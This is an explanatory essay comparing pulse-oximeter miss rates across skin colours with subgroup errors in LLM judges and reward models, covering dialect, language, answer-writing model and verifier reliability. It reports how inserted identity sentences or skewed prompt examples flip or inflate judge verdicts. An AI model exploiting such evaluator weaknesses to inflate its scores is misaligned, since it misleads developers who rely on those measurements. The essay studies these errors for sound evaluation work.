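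Oximeter error can look much smaller as a share of normal oximeter readings than as a share of low blood values. In *Impact of ethnicity on the accuracy of measurements of oxygen saturations*, Bangash, Hodson and colleagues (2022) studied 16,818 stays at four hospitals in Birmingham, England, and counted SaO2 below 94% as low. Among patients whose oximeter read 94% or more, the blood value was low in 8.7% of Black patients and 6.1% of White patients. Among patients whose blood value was low, the same counts imply that the oximeter missed 49% of Black patients and 31% of White patients.

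Those miss rates are high partly because a reading of 94% with a blood value of 93.5% counts as a miss. Still, the true rates could be higher. If a low reading made a blood test twice as likely, the true rates would be about 65% and 48%. The hospital records don't show how much a low reading raised the chance of a blood test.

### Weighting the checks

A hospital that knows how often clinicians check each kind of reading can correct the false-negative rate by weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. In Group A, each of the 270 patients who had a blood test after a low reading counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 patients, which restores the original 900. The one patient with a checked normal reading counts as 100. The corrected false-negative rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The same method gives 25% for Group B.

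Begg and Greenes published the standard version of this correction in 1983. They filled in the missing results instead of weighting the known ones. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* sets out the formula, which looks like this for low oximeter readings:

estimated truly low = a + U × a / (a + b)

Among patients with low readings, a is the number who were checked and had truly low oxygen, b is the number who were checked and had adequate oxygen, and U is the number nobody checked. The formula assumes that the unchecked patients are like the checked ones. It simplifies to a divided by the share of low readings that clinicians checked, so for a single test with two outcomes it is the same as inverse weighting. The hospital repeats the calculation for normal readings and then works out the miss rate from the completed table.

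The correction can change whether a test appears to work. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applied it to an old study of diaphanography, a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those patients, diaphanography appeared to detect 79% of cancers. After correction, the estimate fell to 29%.

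The published percentages imply that about 55% of patients with a positive result had a biopsy, compared with about 6% of those with a negative result. They also imply that the biopsies found only seven cancers that diaphanography had missed. The corrected figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 45%, because the number of missed cancers among more than 800 patients had to be estimated from those seven.

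An oximeter audit would have the same difficulty, since weighting doesn't add information. In the invented example, the hospital would find no misses in Group A more than one time in three, and the corrected miss rate would then be zero.

The correction's greater weakness is the assumption that clinicians choose at random which patients with the same reading to test. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 94%, and the doctor draws blood from the one who looks grey and breathless. That patient is more likely to have low oxygen, but the correction treats both as equally likely to have it.

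Researchers can relax the assumption by using more of the patient's record. One method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing blood result several times from everything in the record, and the spread of the predictions shows part of the uncertainty. de Groot and colleagues recommend this approach but note that it still assumes the record contains the reasons for checking. Researchers can't test that assumption with the data because the blood results they would need are missing. For example, a doctor may order a check because of how a patient looks without recording that impression.

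### The estimate of 573,000 extra misses

Valbuena and colleagues made a similar assumption to estimate the total number of misses. They took the rates of occult hypoxemia from the paired readings, adjusted them for differences between patients, and applied them to all the reassuring readings without a blood test. They estimated that Black patients had about 573,000 more instances of occult hypoxemia over the seven years than they would have had if oximeters had worked as well for them as for White patients. The figure counts readings, so a patient whose oxygen stayed low all night could account for several.

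If the assumption held, patients would also have had occult hypoxemia during more than eight million of the 54 million reassuring readings. It is hard to believe that about one in six such readings on ordinary wards was so badly wrong. More likely, clinicians drew blood when a patient seemed worse than the display suggested, and they were often right. Valbuena and colleagues acknowledge that their rates would then be too high for patients in general.

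The overestimate could be very large. If clinicians were 18 times as likely to draw blood when a reassuring reading was wrong as when it was right, true miss rates of 1.0% in White patients and 1.3% in Black patients would appear in the blood tests as about 15.6% and 19.6%. The number of extra misses would fall from 573,000 to roughly 45,000. The factor of 18 is invented, but nothing in the records rules it out.

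In this example, Black patients still have about 1.3 times the White rate because clinicians are equally good at spotting errors in both groups. Valbuena and colleagues respond similarly to concerns about non-random sampling. They argue that sampling alone could explain the racial gap only if clinicians were better at recognising occult hypoxemia in Black patients and ordered fewer but more accurate tests for them. They know of no evidence for this.

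The reply is persuasive but a little too strong. Clinicians could produce the gap without greater skill with Black patients if they waited until a Black patient looked sicker before ordering the test, because the tests they did order would then show low oxygen more often.

A higher bar for testing Black patients could explain at most about half the gap, assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike. Clinicians would have tested White patients as rarely as Black patients if they had dropped the least worrying 12% of White patients' tests. Even if none of those tests had found occult hypoxemia, dropping them would have raised the White rate only from 15.6% to 17.7%, which is still below the 19.6% rate for Black patients.

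The same argument is less reassuring for the five databases that Wong and colleagues studied, where White patients were twice as likely as Black patients to have a blood-gas test. Asian and Hispanic patients were also tested less often (3.4% and 1.9% of hospital visits, against 5.6% for White patients). If clinicians tested these other groups only when they were sicker, a difference that large could in principle explain the whole racial gap in hidden hypoxemia. However, scores for lung and circulatory failure were similar across the groups, which is some evidence that clinicians were not waiting for the other patients to become much sicker.

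Wong and colleagues instead suspect that, because testing was unequal, hospitals missed hidden hypoxemia in many Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so the study understates the harm to these groups. Both effects could occur together. If only the sickest Black patients get a blood test, the rate of hidden hypoxemia among those tested is higher than the rate among all Black patients, and the hospital still misses cases among those it didn't test.

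EXAKT, the English intensive-care study, largely avoided this problem because staff took the study readings just before routine blood samples, so a falsely normal reading on a study oximeter couldn't prevent the blood test. EXAKT still found higher miss rates in dark skin, so selective testing probably didn't create the racial gap in the hospital records. However, its results can't establish how many misses occurred on the veterans' wards.

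### Why the existing pairs did not reveal a pattern

A doctor who compares one blood result with one oximeter reading sees mostly random error. In Birmingham, the two values agreed to the nearest whole number in only 17% of stays, while the oximeter read higher in 48% and lower in 35%. If the problem had been obvious in each comparison, even a few thousand checks a year could have exposed it.

At the same SaO2, the oximeter read on average only 0.8 points higher in Black patients than in White patients, while its errors had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the errors are normally distributed with that spread, a randomly chosen Black patient's reading would be more inflated than a randomly chosen White patient's about 57% of the time. Nobody would notice such a slight tendency from a handful of cases.

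A hospital would need about 235 pairs from each group, each pair from a different stay, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 points. The four Birmingham hospitals collected 674 suitable pairs from Black patients in a little over four years. Even if they had pooled all their results, they would have needed nearly a year and a half to collect 235.

The scatter also appears outside old records. *Norepinephrine Dose and Pulse Oximetry Agreement During Critical Illness* followed 196 very sick patients and found a mean error of 0.91 points, with a standard deviation of 3.58. Half of the 1,050 readings were at least two points from the blood value, and a clinician used to errors of this size has little reason to remember another.

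Doctors also have other explanations for a bad reading. Bangash and colleagues note that movement, low blood pressure, severe anemia and raised bilirubin (the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice) can affect an oximeter. Several of these are common in people sick enough to need a blood-gas test, so a doctor could explain each discrepancy without thinking of skin color.

Staff could also attribute a discrepancy to the time between the two measurements. A blood value lower than the oximeter reading might mean that the oximeter was wrong, or that the patient had got worse in the meantime. In Birmingham, the measurements were typically 7.6 minutes apart. The blood analyser sent its results straight to the electronic record, but staff typed in the oximeter readings by hand.

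Many blood tests have no oximeter reading taken close enough in time for a fair comparison. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* began with 70,304 intensive-care records that contained both measurements, but discarded 44,330 of them (63%) because the two were taken more than ten minutes apart. Of the 40,738 covid-19 patients in Fawzy and colleagues' study who had at least one blood measurement, only 24,504 had an oximeter reading within ten minutes of one.

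Delays add noise, but they don't seem to create the racial difference. Valbuena and colleagues repeated their analysis with shorter limits on the time between measurements:

| Longest time allowed | Pairs | Extra occult hypoxemia in Black patients, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24,009 | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| 5 minutes | 12,603 | 3.7 (2.0 to 5.5) |
| 2 minutes | 5,305 | 4.6 (1.9 to 7.2) |

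The gap stayed about the same size as the measurements got closer together, which suggests that changes in the patients' oxygen did not cause it. The Birmingham data support this, since the typical delay was almost identical in every ethnic group.

A hospital that wanted to look for the pattern would also have lacked the most important information, its patients' skin color. Veterans' hospitals didn't record it consistently, so Valbuena and colleagues had to use race, which the hospitals had assigned through several administrative processes. The records also didn't show the make of oximeter or the quality of its signal. In Birmingham, ethnicity was missing for 12.9% of the stays that had a pair of measurements.

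When hospital records do contain skin color, it may be there for an unrelated reason. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* analysed 579 surgical patients, out of 742 with available skin color scores. The scores came from Masimo-sponsored trials that routinely recorded skin color, and ordinary hospital care would not have produced them.

Race was a usable substitute, though, and the large databases had held enough pairs for years. The records from 178 hospitals in the 2020 comparison dated from 2014 and 2015, and Birmingham's electronic record system had run since 1999. According to the 2024 review by Martin and colleagues, a series of hospital-record studies appeared between December 2020 and March 2023, after the comparison drew attention to the question. The main obstacle by then was that nobody had the job of sorting routine blood results by group. A doctor uses a blood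 gas to treat the patient, and once the true saturation is known, the earlier oximeter reading no longer matters for that patient's care.

In 1990, Jubran and Tobin showed that sorting paired oximeter and blood-gas readings by race could reveal the difference even with 54 patients, partly because the errors they measured were large. Tobin and Jubran (2022) recall in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* that the mean error was about two percentage points in White patients and more than three in Black patients. They had advised manufacturers to collect data from Black patients and improve the calibration. Thirty-one years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to put an adjusted algorithm into its oximeters.

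The balanced calibration that Masimo's employees describe may be an exception. But because the algorithms are trade secrets, hospitals could judge them only by comparing oximeter readings with blood-gas measurements, and few did so systematically.

### Whether one good check vouches for later readings

Because blood tests are infrequent, a clinician could use one to judge the oximeter for the rest of the day. If the oximeter matches the blood value in the morning, it seems reasonable to trust its reading in the afternoon. Valbuena and colleagues tested this on 3,016 patient-days with two pairs of blood and oximeter measurements.

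They divided the patients into three equal groups by how far the first blood value fell below the first oximeter reading. The table gives the estimated chance of occult hypoxemia later that day when the second oximeter reading was 92%, for the groups with the best and worst agreement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| First pair of the day | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
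| Blood value no more than 0.1 points below the reading | 2.7% (−0.1 to 5.5) | 12.9% (−3.3 to 29.0) |
| Blood value at least 2.5 points below the reading | 32.0% (15.2 to 48.8) | 39.6% (11.5 to 67.7) |

Among patients whose oximeter read well above the blood value at the first check, about a third of White patients and two-fifths of Black patients had occult hypoxemia at the second. A large first error was therefore a strong warning in both groups. Such errors tend to persist in the same patient, so a clinician who finds one should distrust the next reassuring reading.

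A good first check was reassuring for White patients, whose estimated risk was 2.7%. The estimate for Black patients was nearly five times as high but very uncertain, with an interval from below zero to 29%. A probability can't be negative; the lower end results from the approximation used. Because the interval includes the White estimate, this comparison alone can't show that a good check is less reassuring for Black patients.

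A simpler comparison that uses more of the data shows a difference in the same direction. Among patients with no occult hypoxemia at the first check, 6.5% of Black patients and 2.5% of White patients had it at the second. The oximeter's error also varied more between checks in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points compared with 4.1 in White patients. These patients had two blood-gas tests in one day, so their doctors were probably worried about them, and the risk for an ordinary ward patient may be lower.

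Melanin's effect on the reading grows as oxygen falls, which gives an optical reason to expect this result. A morning check could show the oximeter agreeing with the blood at 97%, and the oximeter could still read several points too high when the same patient's saturation dropped to 87% in the afternoon. Valbuena and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and ordinary random error may account for some of the difference.

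Wong and colleagues advise clinicians to remain suspicious when a Black patient has symptoms of low oxygen, even if a recent blood gas matched the oximeter. They also suggest that clinicians note the oximeter reading whenever they draw blood, so that any discrepancy is visible when the result comes back. More frequent blood tests would reveal more errors, but Wong and colleagues consider them invasive and inefficient, and at best a stopgap until hospitals have better oximeters.

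## Where AI judges and reward models err more for some groups

AI developers, like hospitals, have many quick measurements and few trusted ones to check them against. Researchers have begun to compare the two for LLM judges and reward models, and to sort the errors by dialect, language and the model that wrote the answer. Some of these studies show that a proxy is wrong more often for one group, as the oximeter was. Others show only that it gives one group different scores, which isn't evidence of error by itself because the answers might differ in quality.

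### What the scores decide, and how people check them

An LLM judge's verdict may be a score, a choice between two answers or a label such as "unsafe". Researchers combine thousands of these verdicts into a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model obeys. Developers use these figures to compare models and to decide whether a new training method worked.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage of training, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike an oximeter, which doesn't change the blood it measures, the reward model affects the system it scores, so its errors can change how the finished system answers everyone who uses it.

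Many researchers use LLM judges without checking them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, but only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge with human ratings. Papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation, but researchers often collected both sets of ratings without reporting how well the two agreed.

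When researchers check an AI judge, the sample is usually small. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a safety test in several languages, people checked 185 of 6,830 eligible responses, or 2.7%. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people checked 198 outputs, a 5% sample from one model. Both shares are much larger than in the veterans' hospitals, where there was one blood test per 2,250 reassuring readings. Both samples were also random, whereas a doctor orders a blood test because something looks wrong.

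Small samples are still a poor way to find differences between subgroups. The 185 responses covered 36 combinations of model and test set-up, with five or six from each. Suppose a judge misses 20% of unsafe answers in one combination, and all five checked answers there are unsafe. The check would find no misses about one time in three. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calls current practice ad hoc and says researchers have very little guidance on how many human ratings to keep.

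Checks usually report the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, which can make the judge look more reliable than it is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences. A judge with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. With no ties and evenly split verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

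### Dialect and identity

Programs that grade text made errors on dialect before LLM judges existed. The best-known examples are toxicity classifiers, which flag online posts as abusive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five different datasets.

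Those are differences in labels, so they don't show how often the classifiers were wrong. But when Sap and colleagues told human annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the human labels used to train such classifiers were wrong.

HateCheck, a later test, includes hateful and harmless sentences that share the same slur or swear word, and each sentence has a clear correct label. In some of the harmless ones, people use a slur about their own group with pride or affection. Four classifiers labeled only about 18 to 40% of those sentences correctly, though their errors were false alarms, meaning they flagged harmless sentences as hateful.

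In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem in 17 reward models. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model is right when it scores the preferred answer higher. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, the paper's name for the same variety of English. It applied ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling words as speakers pronounce them.

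All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by an average of 4 percentage points (range 1 to 7). Twelve of the drops were statistically significant. The models' average error rate rose from about 22% on the original text to about 26%. One of the best models fell from 89% to 85% accuracy, which is about a third more errors.

Some of the new errors would matter to a user. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a number when the prompt was in the original English, but the ranking reversed when the prompt was rewritten without the word "is".

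Like the oximeter studies, this study measured error against a reference, but its labels are a weaker reference than a blood test. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences still held after the rewriting, and some of those preferences weren't human judgments. For those, RewardBench had paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and counted the strong model's answer as better.

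The rewritten text is also artificial. In earlier tests of the spelling software, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated its output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unnatural text rather than the dialect itself.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the models gave to two versions of the same text. All 17 models scored the original version higher than the machine-rewritten one. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no clear preference. These pairs were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither result is conclusive.

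The models also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt was in African American Language. This difference may not be an error, because it isn't clear what the right scores would be. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot using the dialect less trustworthy than one using standard English.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how explicit statements of identity affect AI judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of bias and 18 judges, seven of which are reward models. It starts with pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For the race and gender tests, the researchers put a sentence such as "I am black" or "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer, then counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

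The race sentence reversed an average of about 32% of the reward models' correct verdicts (range 18 to 55%) and about 24% of the LLM judges' (range 13 to 40%). On average, the gender sentence also affected reward models more than LLM judges.

The reversed verdicts are errors when measured against human labels, but they don't establish racial bias. When an answer to a factual question opens with "I am black," the remark is irrelevant, and a judge might mark down an answer for any irrelevant remark. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add equally irrelevant sentences, either about other groups or about nothing personal, and compare the results.

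### Language

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on language. Seven AI judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The questions and answer key were the same in every language, so harder questions or stricter human markers can't explain a fall in accuracy.

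Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gaps were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering, and larger in the humanities and social sciences. These gaps are differences in error, because the comparison held the correct answer constant, much as EXAKT compared patients at the same SaO2.

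The judges also compared an English answer with one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were right more often if the correct answer was in English, so they chose some wrong answers because those answers were in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. One almost always favored the English answer, and another almost always favored the non-English one.

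Researchers often don't check AI judges in the languages where the judges do worst. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that eight reported no comparison with human or other trusted labels. Three of those eight had used judges on low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training models. Another paper built a judge to rate dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

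The survey also describes an earlier comparison with human ratings, which found that AI judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when human opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. An evaluator who relied on these scores would overestimate the quality of answers in those languages, much as pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

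Safety evaluations provide less direct evidence. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a GPT-4o judge labelled more Igbo and Swahili responses harmful after machine translation into English. The judge may have missed harm in the original text, or the translations may have made harmless text look worse. A second judge labelled fewer responses harmful than GPT-4o did in every lower-resource language. The study had no human labels for the individual responses, so it can't establish which explanation is right or which judge was more accurate.

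*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared its judge's labels with human labels on 600 responses in six languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Khmer. The labels differed on 45 responses, and in 32 of those the judge recorded a refusal but the human annotator did not. This error makes a model look safer than it is when the request is harmful, but half of the requests were harmless. The sample also contained no English responses, so it can't show that the judge did worse in these languages than in English.

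Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available moderation systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written and labelled. They measured whether each system could rank hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones as well as an individual native speaker could. The systems did worse than the speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company, though the study didn't test any commercial product.

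They also found that a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst if researchers report only false positives. If it flags almost nothing in that language, it raises few false alarms but lets harmful messages through. EXAKT found the same pattern in oximeters, which gave fewer false alarms in darker skin because they missed more cases of low oxygen.

One way to avoid the problem is to have the judge read only English. In the *M-GATE* benchmark (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), each model translated an English text into another language and back. A panel of LLM judges then compared the two English versions, and the researchers checked the panel's judgments against those of professional annotators. This works for translation, but checking whether advice in Yoruba is safe still requires a person or model that reads Yoruba well.

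M-GATE also tests how well models judge grammar directly in other languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors, and kept those that were hardest for models. The best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' errors were mostly faulty sentences they accepted. Scores would probably be higher on ordinary text, since these sentences were chosen to be difficult.

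### The model that wrote the answer

A judge can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. The subgroups here are texts rather than people, but the error can still lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated and extended an earlier study of hate speech written by language models. They collected 16,524 responses from nine models, too many to label by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini label each one as hateful, not hateful or not applicable (mostly refusals). People then checked 100 responses from each model and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 788 of the 900 (87.6%), but the number of disagreements varied greatly between models.

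| Model that wrote the responses | Disagreements per 100 |
|---|---|
| OPT | 36 |
| Dolly | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |

The other three models account for the remaining 36 disagreements. With 100 responses from each model, chance can't explain the difference between 36 and 0. A researcher who checked only GPT-5-nano's responses would have concluded that the judge made no errors.

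The judge's error against human labels differed between models, but its task was also harder for some models than for others. GPT-5-nano refused most requests and, according to the judge, produced no hate speech, so there was little to get wrong. Smaller models sometimes wrote incoherent text, which is harder to classify. All 17 of GPT-4's disagreements were responses that people marked as not applicable and the judge marked as not hateful, which is a much less serious error than missing a slur.

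The judge's errors also usually went in the opposite direction from the oximeter's. The judge called 58 harmless responses hateful and 19 hateful responses harmless. Those 19 were about 8% of the responses that people considered hateful.

Becker and colleagues also ran the judge on the original study's human-labelled responses and compared its performance by the group each text was about. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that the judge catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct. The score was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, compared with 0.96 for texts about Christians.

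That is a large gap in error against human labels, but it doesn't show whether the judge missed more hate or wrongly flagged more harmless texts. F1 also rises when more of the texts are hateful, even if the judge is no better at telling hateful texts from the rest. Both the original study and the new one found more hate in texts about religious groups, which could explain some of the gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, avoided this difficulty by using a measure that doesn't depend on how many answers are right. The measure is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Fiedler had two judges mark the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to exam questions with a known answer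 key.

In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 marked Gemma 3's and Qwen's answers about equally well, with scores of 0.64 and 0.67 for its marking. In biology, its marking scored only 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.53 on Qwen's. The 95% confidence interval for the biology difference was 0.19 to 0.51, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The other judge, Mistral Large, also marked Gemma 3's biology answers less well, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, so the problem wasn't just that Gemma 4 was marking an older model from its own family.

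Such differences can distort comparisons between two models, because a judge that accepts more wrong answers from one makes that model look better than it is. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on only one of the models can even reverse the true ranking. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a related error, in which a GPT-4o-mini judge overstated how often people preferred Claude 4 Opus's answers.

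### Errors that run in one direction

An evaluation can tolerate a lot of random error because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. An oximeter's error in dark skin is more dangerous because it tends to shift readings upward, making patients seem healthier than they are. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) produced a similar shift in an LLM judge by changing only the examples in its instructions.

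The judge, a small model named LLaMA-3.1-8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Its instructions included four worked examples, each with a yes or no verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the number of yes examples while keeping the answers being judged the same. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements. The table gives the results for one dataset, where the human consensus was yes for 56.5% of the answers.

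| Yes examples | Judge accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three yes examples, the judge's acceptance rate was almost 30 points above the human consensus on one dataset and almost 20 points above it on the other. Using one yes example and three no examples did not lower the rate on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer yes, so the yes examples strengthened that tendency and the no examples only offset it.

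The consensus rejected 87 of the 200 answers in the table. With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 76% of those rejected answers, compared with 38 to 46% for the other example sets. But its overall agreement with the consensus was 63.5%, within the 59 to 68.5% range of the other sets. A developer who looked only at agreement would have missed the problem, just as A_RMS stayed nearly level while oximeters missed more cases of low oxygen.

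These errors are measured against human labels, but the shift applied to answers in general, and the study didn't compare groups. It also tested only one set of examples skewed in each direction. The set with three "yes" examples had a different mix of question types from the others, though a smaller test with single examples also found that "yes" examples raised scores. The examples might affect a larger judge less.

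A judge can also err toward accepting responses even when no one has skewed its examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often models gave harmful responses. To check the judge, two people labelled 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. They agreed with it on 93% of the 200 but labelled 112 unsafe. These figures imply that the judge passed about 13 harmful responses and wrongly flagged only about one.

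The judge could miss a larger share of harmful responses than its 93% agreement suggests. Suppose it labels 1,000 responses, calling 900 safe and flagging 100. If 117 (13%) of the safe labels are wrong and 99 of the flags are right, it would miss 54% of the harmful responses, compared with only 12% in the evenly balanced sample. The cause is the same as in the hospital records, where doctors checked few of the normal readings and so saw few of the misses.

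The paper argues that its comparison of training methods is conservative, because the lenient judge misses some harm and so shrinks the measured gap between a worse method and a better one. This is right if the judge misses about the same share of harm from every method. Fiedler's results are a reason to test that assumption, since a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers.

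Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main judge wrongly called six responses unsafe and missed one unsafe response. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used judges to decide whether sources supported an AI system's claims. Grok 4.1 Fast missed 14 claims that one annotator labelled unsupported and flagged six that the annotator labelled supported, while GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator labelled supported. Each LLM judge needs its own check because LLM judges have no common direction of error, unlike oximeters of different makes, which melanin biases in the same direction.

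### Whether stronger judges or panels solve the problem

Many of the worst results come from small or old models, so better judges should probably make fewer of these errors. They are less prone to some well-known biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on 419 difficult pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the smallest judge's verdict in 32% of cases, compared with 12 to 15% for the strongest family of judges, made by MiniMax. Sensitivity to meaningless padding fell from 55% to about 13%.

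Norman and colleagues found even less sensitivity to length in their 21 judges, which included leading models from April 2026. The correlation between verdict and difference in answer length was below 0.011 for every judge. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one added padding to an answer and the other looked at natural differences in length.

Position bias varied between judges. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first answer departed from 50%. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for the newer GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for a small Qwen model. Repeating the test can't reveal an error that is the same each time. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts on every repeat, yet had a position bias above 10 points.

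Stronger judges are also much more accurate overall. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best two judges in that study were right about 96% of the time, while several others were right less than 70%. That is a strong reason to use the best available judge. But neither study broke down its errors by dialect or language, so a judge with a low average error could still err more often for a small group.

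Sabadin and colleagues compared systems of different strength across languages. The more capable systems were better at separating hateful from harmless text in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew. Average accuracy can also hide susceptibility to bias. Two reward models both had about 83% accuracy on JudgeBiasBench's original pairs, but the added cues reversed 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

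A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang found that judges' errors overlap heavily. Across repeated votes from the same judge, errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

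The study didn't test whether panel members share errors about particular groups of people. Mire and colleagues' results suggest they might, because all 17 reward models lost accuracy on the same rewritten text. A panel of those models probably would too.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of language models that agreed with people about 95% of the time while missing most of the faulty items in a grammar test. Human judges considered 5.5% of the items faulty. The panel flagged only 1.7%, so even if every flag was right, it found less than a third of the faulty items. It was worse at finding them than a single human judge. A panel that never flagged anything would have agreed with people almost as often.

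## How access to ground truth differs between oximetry and AI evaluation

Doctors everywhere accept one reference measurement for blood oxygen, the arterial blood gas test. AI evaluators grade proofs, medical advice and jokes, and the best available reference differs by task. Some references are more dependable than a blood gas test, and some tasks have no reference. The oximeter's history is therefore a better guide to some kinds of AI evaluation than to others.

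### Proofs and software tests

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents solved a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents solved it about 88 hours after their launch, and a model spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

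The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it has no obvious way to favor one group. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the problem people meant to pose. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five widely used test sets and their variants. The checks found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples and assumptions that contradict each other. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model can get credit for a trivial proof. Some of the 398 come from the same problem appearing in several variants, so the count isn't an error rate.

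Finding other defects takes a mathematician. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of machine-written formal statements in graduate-level analysis did not match the intended meaning. It gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal statement omits the condition that the set is nonempty, it is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum.

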